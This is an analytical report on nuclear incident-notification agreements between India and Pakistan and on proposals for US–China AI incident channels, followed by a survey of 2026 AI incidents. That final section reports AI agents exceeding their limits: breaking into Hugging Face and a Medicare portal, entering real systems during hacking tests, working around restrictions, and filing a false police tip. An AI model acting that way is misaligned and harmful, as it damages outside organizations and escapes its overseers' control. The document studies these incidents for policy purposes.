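India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, in a memorandum signed at Lahore, they promised to tell each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could cause fallout or a nuclear war. They also promised to announce ballistic missile tests. They took more than six years to reach a detailed agreement on missile tests and eight to reach one on nuclear incidents.

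The 2005 agreement is stricter than Article 4 of the 1971 agreement in several ways. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) requires each country to give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day period in which it plans a test, whatever direction the missile will fly. The launch site and the missile's planned path must be at least 40 kilometers from the border and the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and the planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometers away.

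These distances matter because a missile launched near the two countries' shared border could cross it before anyone had found the relevant notice. The distances also allow the notices to be brief. The standard form gives only the period of the test and confirms that the launch site, impact area and path obey the rules, without naming the places or the type of missile. The Soviet–American launch agreement of 1988, by contrast, requires notices to give the launch and impact areas.

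The agreement covers only ballistic missiles launched from land or sea at surface targets. India tested two air defence missiles on 3 October 2005, as the foreign ministers met in Islamabad for the signing, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that the agreement did not apply to these missiles.

India and Pakistan signed their nuclear accident agreement in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, days after bombers attacked a train running between the two countries. Arab News' *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal* reports that the foreign ministers condemned the attack and held their talks as planned. *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, repeats much of the 1971 wording, including the promise about safeguards.

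The agreement between India and Pakistan adds fallout as a reason for giving notice. The country where an accident happens must report it if radioactive material crosses the border, even if nobody would mistake the accident for an attack, and must try to limit the contamination. But the agreement covers only an "accident relating to nuclear weapons". It omits the unauthorized and unexplained incidents that the Lahore memorandum covered, so it is doubtful whether either country would have to report a stolen weapon. This omission is surprising because both governments worry about terrorism.

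| Agreement | What became of the 1971 duties | Duration | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| France–Soviet Union, 1976 | Kept safeguards, accident notice and careful conduct; dropped notices about warning systems and launches, and the duty to make a weapon safe | No term stated | Élysée–Kremlin link |
| Britain–Soviet Union, 1977 | Kept notice of nuclear accidents | Still listed among British–Soviet agreements in 1988 | London–Kremlin hotline |
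| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Kept launch notice and consultation; added a three-day deadline and minimum distances from the border | Five years, extendable | Foreign ministries and high commissions |
| India–Pakistan, 2007 | Kept safeguards, accident notice, careful conduct and consultation; dropped unauthorized incidents and notices about warning systems; added fallout | Five years, extendable if both agree | Hotlines between the foreign secretaries and between the heads of military operations |

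Because the accident agreement has a five-year term, either government can let it lapse and avoid the embarrassment of withdrawing. India and Pakistan renewed it in 2012, a day after it had run out, according to India TV's *India Pak extend deal on cutting risk of nuke weapon accidents*. They renewed it again in 2017, when relations were poor. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) gives the new term as 2017 to 2022. There seems to be no public announcement of a further renewal. If the two governments did not renew it, the agreement expired on 20 February 2022, seventeen days before an emergency of the kind in which people might have expected it to help.

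### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. A cruise missile flies under power and can change course, whereas a ballistic missile coasts to its target after its engines burn out.

Pakistan's air force detected the missile by its own means. According to the Pakistani military, its air defense center picked up a fast object near Sirsa, in northern India, at 6:43 p.m. The object headed southwest toward an Indian firing range, then turned and crossed the border. It flew 124 kilometers over Pakistan at about 40,000 feet, a height that airliners use, and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It had no warhead, and it damaged some property but hurt nobody.

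On the evening of 10 March a Pakistani military spokesman described the missile's flight at a press conference and demanded an explanation. India first publicly acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened. Its defence ministry said India had accidentally fired the missile, blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable".

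The Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations have a hotline, which the 2007 agreement names as a channel for urgent information. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that India did not use it, and that Indian officers instead hurried to shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch. They also said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the flight seemed wrong. Neither government has confirmed this account in full, but Pakistan's Foreign Office complained that India had failed to inform it immediately.

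Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India investigated alone. In August 2022 the Indian government announced that it had dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The phrase "technical malfunction" in India's first statement was therefore misleading at best. A government that gives notice quickly will often get the cause wrong, so a first message should probably leave it out. On 9 March Pakistan mainly needed to know that the launch was a mistake, that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming.

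Neither agreement obliged India to send that message. The 2005 agreement applies to ballistic missiles and requires three days' notice, which nobody can give of an accident. The 2007 agreement, even if it was still in force, applies to nuclear weapons, and India fired a conventional missile. Its clause on accidents with a "security implication" for the other country narrows the duty to report nuclear accidents and does not extend it to other weapons.

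American and Soviet negotiators had already dealt with this problem in September 1976, with the ATOM 444 message for stray missiles. But France had exchanged its letters with Moscow two months earlier, and the protocol containing the codes was probably still secret in 2007. The governments that copied the 1971 agreement had the published text to work from, which did not include the ATOM 444 message.

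Defining the duty by type of weapon kept the agreements short and spared two hostile armies from reporting every stray shell or drone along a disputed border. But radar operators cannot see what a missile is carrying. The Pakistani officers tracking the BrahMos had to judge what it was from its speed, height and course, while the Indian officers who knew it was unarmed had no duty to tell them. A better rule might have required notice whenever one country's missile crossed, or seemed about to cross, the other's border without orders.

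### Restraint without notice

The BrahMos launch may also be evidence that notification matters less than its supporters think. Pakistan received no notice and did not retaliate. It tracked the missile, examined the wreckage and protested through diplomats. The flight lasted about seven minutes, so even a prompt call from India would probably have reached the right Pakistani officer after the missile had landed.

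This is a fair objection to any claim that a hotline call could have stopped a response while the missile was in flight. It applies less to the period afterwards, when Pakistani commanders had to decide whether to expect a second missile and whether to fire one of their own. If the Bloomberg account is right, they decided without any word from India. Their restraint was also partly due to luck, since the single missile was unarmed and killed no one, and a ceasefire along the Line of Control had largely held for a year.

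Conditions were very different in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. This time India deliberately fired missiles at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether a BrahMos heading for the Nur Khan air base was carrying a nuclear warhead. A missile launched by accident during the fighting would have looked like part of the attack. Pakistan might not have believed a notice from India that the launch was accidental, but without one it would have had no reason to consider that possibility.

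The hotline between the heads of military operations kept working during the fighting, and the two officers used it on 10 May to arrange the ceasefire. In April Pakistan had claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, but on 1 January 2026 the two governments still exchanged lists of their nuclear installations, as they do every year under a separate agreement not to attack them.

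The status of the other two agreements is less clear. The missile-test agreement was working, though imperfectly, in March 2024, when Pakistan's Foreign Office said India had announced a test but had not given the full three days' notice. If India and Pakistan quietly renewed the accident agreement for five years in 2022, they will have to decide by February 2027 whether to renew it again.

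## Proposals to apply the agreement to AI, 2018–2026

The governments that copied the 1971 agreement used it for nuclear weapons and missiles. Around 2020, writers in the United States and China began looking for Cold War agreements that might suit military AI, starting with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Christian Ruhl turned to the Accidents Measures Agreement in 2024, and in 2026 other researchers tried to design an arrangement that the US and Chinese governments might use.

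### Rules of the road for drones

*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) argued that confidence-building measures could help governments manage the risks of military AI. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as sharing information, announcing exercises and admitting observers, that make rivals less likely to go to war by mistake. The Accidents Measures Agreement is an early example.

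Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre went into more detail in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They were worried about autonomous ships and aircraft in contested places such as the South China Sea. The captain of a warship understands that the government wants to defend its claims without starting a war. An autonomous vessel, they wrote, just follows its programming, and nobody can recall it if it has lost its radio link. AI models have become much better at following loose instructions since 2021, but a foreign navy still cannot see what instructions a drone has, so if the drone opens fire, the navy has to guess whether anyone meant it to.

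Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would mainly set rules for how autonomous craft behave near foreign forces. Governments might also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult after an incident, perhaps over a hotline. Rules about behaviour are attractive because other countries can check compliance. A ship's crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they cannot inspect its software.

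Such rules tend to fail when states gain by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to obey the old rules on attacking merchant ships, which left them exposed, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Incidents between US and Chinese forces also continued after the two countries signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014.

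Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. A chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, suggested that the United States, Russia and China work out an incidents agreement through a standing dialogue. The commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because a country could prove compliance only by showing foreign inspectors its weapons' code. An agreement on visible behaviour would not require countries to reveal that code.

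The commissioners also considered sharing safeguards with rivals. They cited the American decision in the 1970s to share the technology of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. But they were not sure that AI had an equivalent that would prevent unauthorized or accidental escalation without making the other side's weapons much more effective.

Thomas Shugart, a naval specialist, later developed the incidents idea in a study for the same think tank. According to CNAS (2024), the study recommends agreeing on possible exclusion zones for armed drones, keeping nuclear weapons off them, and finding ways to indicate that an operator has lost control of one. A signal from the drone could serve part of the purpose of a 1971 notice, and would be faster because it would go directly to nearby ships and aircraft. Shugart also thought the United States could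 adopt some measures alone if China would not agree.

The older rules leave a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it. According to a CNAS (2024) commentary, the pilot would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew.

### Ruhl's AI Incidents Measures Agreement

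Rules for drones are of little use for a model running in a data center, because passing ships cannot observe it. Ruhl, who managed the fund that had paid for Shugart's study, wanted an agreement covering civilian frontier models as well as military systems.

Ruhl's proposal carries over two duties from the 1971 agreement. The governments would report AI accidents over a new or existing hotline and announce some planned activities in advance. In place of missile launches, Ruhl suggested announcing major training runs, in which a developer creates a new model, and the deployment of new military AI systems. A 2023 executive order already required American companies to tell their own government about large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ruhl did not take up the duties to maintain safeguards, to make a stray weapon harmless or to report unidentified objects, all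 of which would be harder to apply to AI.

Including civilian models changes the agreement significantly, because the 1971 text deals mostly with weapons that the two governments owned. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a leading AI lab in a third country has trained a highly advanced system that has begun amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China might want to call Washington, and the two governments might have only minutes to avert a catastrophe.

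Neither government owns the system in Ruhl's scenario, so the nearest parallel is the duty in Article 2 to report an unexplained incident, regardless of who owns the bomb. But the two governments in the scenario also work together to stop the system. That looks more like the joint action over third countries that Kissinger kept out of the agreement in 1970, and it would require much more trust than notification would.

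Ruhl conceded that China had a history of ignoring hotlines in a crisis, as it did when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, but he took this as a reason to build the habit of using them. A case from 2020 is more hopeful. American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election, and they reportedly used the defense telephone link to reassure it. But both sides wanted that reassurance to get through, so an accident that embarrassed one of them would be a harder test.

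### A voluntary channel

In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, then produced two designs for handling incidents.

Elmgren and Koh proposed a channel that would be weaker than Ruhl's agreement. It would be voluntary and carry only information, so a government that kept quiet would not be breaking a promise. Officials would use it for routine exchanges between emergencies to check that it worked and that they knew whom to contact.

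Proponents give several reasons for not relying on the existing lines between the US and China. A call on the defense telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, and the people at either end may not know enough about AI to judge what they hear. The two governments also have no agreed definitions or procedures for AI incidents. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

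Elmgren and Koh propose putting civilian agencies in charge, because political disputes may disrupt military contacts especially easily. This reasoning is only partly convincing, since disputes can disrupt civilian contacts too. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, but it also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drug trafficking.

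The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government, would supply the expertise. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

A three-tier framework would govern when and how officials used the channel. Elmgren and Koh do not specify the tiers in their provisional outline, but they draw on distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body. Information sharing is usually continuous and can be informal, as when a developer briefs officials on a new capability. Incident reporting means formally telling a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. Elmgren and Koh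 prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" suggests regulation.

### A standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would begin with regular meetings. Their dialogue would have four functions:

1. develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
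3. establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity representatives and people from industry. The dialogue would cover civilian and military AI, and existing defense channels would handle military systems in the physical world. The governments would introduce the dialogue in phases.

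The two IAPS designs are compatible. A notification channel could be the dialogue's third function, and Elmgren and Koh suggest placing their channel inside or alongside a standing dialogue. The designs differ mainly on what must come first. Godek and Elmgren list shared definitions before notification procedures, while Elmgren and Koh offer a working definition and want to start building the channel now.

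After the two governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel, IAPS recommended a standard written template for serious incidents in another memo. American and Soviet negotiators had also agreed on standard messages in the ATOM protocol of 1976.

### Which events count

Ruhl gives examples of AI incidents but doesn't define the term, and Godek and Elmgren leave the definition to the two governments. Elmgren and Koh limit their definition to urgent dangers to life or property, and exclude clearly hostile acts that investigators have traced to a state. Under their proposal, officials would not use the channel to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.

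These limits would keep the most serious disputes out of the channel, but the exclusion of hostile acts is hard to apply. If an AI system attacks a power grid, officials may not know for weeks whether a government is behind it, and by then a notice would be of little use. The exclusion therefore works only if officials can use the channel while they are still unsure.

Theft of model weights is another awkward case, because copying a file does not obviously endanger anyone until somebody uses the model. Elmgren and Koh still give it as an example of when officials would need to reach their counterparts quickly, at least if the stolen weights are spreading out of control.

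*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when a country should raise an AI incident internationally. No government or international body had yet put such criteria into working form. According to a shorter account of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, officials would first check that AI helped cause the event and that it did not fall into an excluded area such as military use. They would then escalate some events immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm. These include theft of model weights, a developer's loss of control over a system, and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For other events, officials would weigh the harm and how far it might spread.

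A list of events is easier to apply than the 1971 agreement's risk-of-war test, because a government can usually tell whether someone has stolen a company's model weights once the company has alerted it. But a list will omit dangers that its drafters did not foresee, so it probably also needs a general clause.

### Chinese proposals

In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States. Horowitz and Scharre noted that his proposal included military AI and drew on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It predated both American papers that made the same comparison.

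The Chinese proposal closest to the Accidents Measures Agreement comes from Qi Haotian of Peking University, who proposes that China and the United States communicate promptly when military AI causes an accident or behaves abnormally. Qi's essay cites the American and Soviet experience with hotlines and nuclear agreements. It appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University.

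Qi would limit the channel to establishing whether an anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading. Officials would not use it to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame. A short template would cover the time, the affected sector, signs of faking, steps to contain the problem, and how confident the sender was about who or what had caused it.

Elmgren and Koh would keep all attribution out of the channel. Qi's version seems more useful in a crisis, because the recipient will most want to know whether the sender suspects a hostile state. It is also riskier, because a tentative suspicion may sound like an accusation.

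Other contributors to the collection have different priorities. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that published it, wants stronger channels for major AI incidents and warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. In military matters, Sun Chenghao would rather build on existing principles than rush into talks, and sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI. Dong Ting would extend existing crisis channels to cover AI-made videos and other fakes, giving the two governments a few hours to check them before responding politically.

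Official Chinese statements are more general. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures to prevent loss of control, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of such statements compiled by MIRI, an American AI safety organization. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is good evidence that Beijing takes AI accidents seriously, but weaker evidence that it would tell Washington about one.

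### A duty, a code of conduct or a habit of meeting

The choice of precedent affects what the two governments would be promising.

| Precedent | AI proposal | What governments promise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Ruhl | To give notice | Knowing that an incident has happened and that it counts |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Horowitz and Scharre; NSCAI | To follow a code of conduct | Behaviour that the other side can see |
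| US–China maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | Godek and Elmgren | To keep meeting | Both sides continuing to turn up |

A duty to notify can make silence a breach, which gives the other side something definite to complain about. But the duty needs a reasonably clear trigger, and the vague one in the 1971 agreement leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A code of conduct suits drones because they can be observed from ships and aircraft, but one would be hard to write for an AI model that can cause damage through someone else's computers.

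Regular meetings are the easiest measure to agree on, because officials can start before they have settled what an incident is. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both find the talks useful. But either government can easily call the meetings off. China cancelled the maritime consultations, along with other military contacts, over Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and the consultations did not resume until 2024. If an AI dialogue lapsed whenever relations soured, the two governments would be without it when an unexplained AI incident was most likely to look like an attack.

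By the end of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had a duty to report nuclear incidents, a code of conduct for their navies and a commission that met at least twice a year. The duty to report came first. For AI, it probably makes more sense to start with the meetings, because American and Chinese officials still have to agree on what an AI incident is, whereas American and Soviet negotiators already knew what a nuclear weapon was.

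### Whether voluntary notice adds anything

One objection to a voluntary channel for reporting AI accidents is that governments can already report them by telephone if they want to, and could ignore the channel if they wanted to hide an accident. The nuclear record partly supports this objection. The United States did not volunteer news of its false alarms in 1979 and 1980 even though it had signed the 1971 agreement, and Gorbachev had good reasons apart from the agreement to report the accident on K-219.

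The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the US and Chinese governments set up a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and model theft. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for from the next round of talks. They preferred regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a promise to get in touch when something urgent happened.

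The United States sent mainly technical experts to AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. An incident channel could fail in the same way if an engineer's warning reached a diplomat who could not interpret it.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through.

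Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, and that this could cause confusion. They reply that a voluntary channel is among the cheapest tools available and takes time to build, so waiting for better domestic reporting may take too long. The 1971 agreement supports their point about timing, since the United States and the Soviet Union took another five years after signing it to agree on standard messages.

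However, a channel that requires little of either government is not necessarily useful, and it may come to require more. China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements with the United States, and could do so again. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, so that neither treats its participation as a favour to the other. The governments may be equally worried when they set up the channel, but this could change if one country's models pulled far ahead or had most of the accidents.

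The better argument for a voluntary channel is that officials may fail to give notice even when they want to. An official who has just learned that an AI system is attacking computers abroad may not know whom to call, what the other side needs to hear or whether anyone there will understand it. A named contact and a short form would help with all three problems. They would not persuade a government that preferred to keep the attack secret, but regular contact would at least give its rival someone to ask.

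## The AI incidents of 2026 and how they were detected

Officials can use a named contact and a short form only if they know an incident has happened. In several of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, both the company running the system and the people affected took weeks or months to find out. Most of these incidents did little harm, and few would have met the threshold Elmgren and Koh proposed for their channel. But companies and governments have published enough dates to show who noticed each incident and how long it took others to learn of it.

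### Intrusions during training and testing

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, had attacked it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its own infrastructure and began cancelling the login credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel more credentials that the investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the intruders were its own models.

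OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Eight days later, Moon reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had found breaches of other services too. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a separate report the same day.

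OpenAI also changed its explanation of the cause, first treating the episode mainly as a security problem but later concluding that the models had resorted to illegitimate strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. India's first explanation of the stray BrahMos missile in 2022 did not hold up either. OpenAI's first public statement did correctly identify whose agents were involved, which was what Hugging Face most needed to know.

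On 30 July, Anthropic reported three intrusions by its own models after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model has read, written and done. The search missed a fourth intrusion, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organization's computer system in January. Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

All four intrusions happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the systems they entered were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing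 else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although it relies on the first scan picking out the right transcripts and on Claude judging the conduct of other Claude models.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, noticed another case in its trials of Claude Mythos 5. It reported on the trials on 4 August. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left the internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

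### The Medicare statistics service

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, or had deleted anything.

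Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, seems not to have noticed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited about four more weeks before telling the agency. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for members of the public to report security weaknesses.

The agency's security team saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, according to AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously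 unacceptable’* (2026).

Norway had a similar problem before its 1995 rocket launch, when it sent Moscow a letter that looked like any other letter about scientific rockets. OpenAI's email was more informative because it described what the model had done and offered a briefing. But it went to an inbox for routine tip-offs, where staff had no reason to expect news that an American company's AI system had broken into a government website.

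### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, during an automated Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form as though it might know something about one of them.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police department complained of a "two-month delay", but more than eleven weeks had passed between the tip and the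 notice.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of these involved websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic described the effects as minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

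The Straits Times listed the White House among the organizations affected, probably because it misread that briefing. A Chinese official who knew of the incident only from that article might have believed that an American AI model had got into the US president's computers.

### The report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military "swung into action".

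An analyst working for US Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up the mistaken conclusion in the military's usual format for such reports. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

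The details come from four people whom CNN did not name. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, this incident closely resembles the false alarm of November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on the screens American officers used to watch for real ones. In both cases people took bad information seriously because it came in a format they trusted. In 1979 officers could check the screens against satellites and radars within minutes, but here someone had to go back and question the analysis.

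A boarding would have been very hard for Beijing to interpret. Chinese officials would have seen American troops seize a Chinese ship on their commanders' orders, so the operation would have been neither accidental nor unauthorized in the sense of the 1971 agreement. The mistake was in the intelligence, which only the Americans could see. There seems to be no public record that Washington told Beijing about the error before CNN reported it.

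### Who noticed first

The table gives the five cases with the clearest dates. The numbers of days run from the event.

| Incident | Where the effect fell | Event | Who noticed first | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a real computer system | An outside organization | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Chatbot error in a US military report | Chinese ship in the Middle East | Spring | US officials, before the boarding | No known notice to China | 18 September, by CNN |
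| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Australian government | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | American company | July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face already knew; the link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false murder tip | Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |

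In three of the five cases, the company that ran the model found the incident by going through its own records. Hugging Face was the only victim to notice first. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine more to report it. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, and it then took at least another 29 to send its email. A strict duty to give notice could have shortened only the time between finding each incident and reporting it.

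More serious incidents were not always detected sooner. The intrusion that OpenAI considers its worst was the one that the victim noticed soonest, and a large intrusion probably leaves more traces than a false tip on a web form. But Anthropic's January intrusion, which the company assessed as more serious than the tip, stayed hidden for about seven months. The table includes only incidents that somebody found and made public, so it cannot show how many remain undiscovered.

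### What a rival state could have seen

China could have seen very little of this for itself. It had no obvious way to see an American company's agent visiting an Australian website, and even less chance of seeing a false tip in a Philadelphia spam folder. Beijing could read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, but for the next five days it had no public way of knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The crew of the Chinese ship might have noticed American aircraft, but they could not have learned anything about a chatbot from seeing them.

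Governments can observe nuclear weapons and missiles much more easily. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, and seismic stations in many countries recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, even though its yield was less than a kiloton. No government can keep the energy from a launch or an explosion inside its borders, so other states can detect it with their own instruments and without anyone's permission.

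Even these instruments leave some questions open. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that looked like a nuclear test. Experts still argue about whether it was one, but the United States at least knew there was an event to explain.

Outsiders can learn little about what an AI model in a data center is doing from the power it draws or the data it exchanges over the internet. The useful evidence is in company logs and transcripts, which can contain evidence about foreign states as well as the models. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor using Claude to compile information on American naval forces. The information came from public sources, so the US Navy could hardly have detected the work from its ships.

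Companies also struggle to read their own logs. No team could read 481 million transcripts, and in the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were finding incidents by searching old records. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the whole archive would face the same task and know less about how the company ran its tests.

### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

A government weighs silence about an accident differently when outsiders can detect it, as the Soviet Union learned in 1986. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away.

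The plant's managers first suspected a leak of their own and evacuated most of the staff. But measuring stations elsewhere in Sweden were recording the same rise. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening a Soviet newsreader announced the accident in a few sentences, almost three days after the explosion.

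By then silence had gained Moscow very little abroad. Foreign governments had learned from their own instruments that something terrible had happened, and they had good reason to doubt whatever the Soviet government told them next. Gorbachev had been through this when he sent Reagan a prompt message about the submarine K-219 that October.

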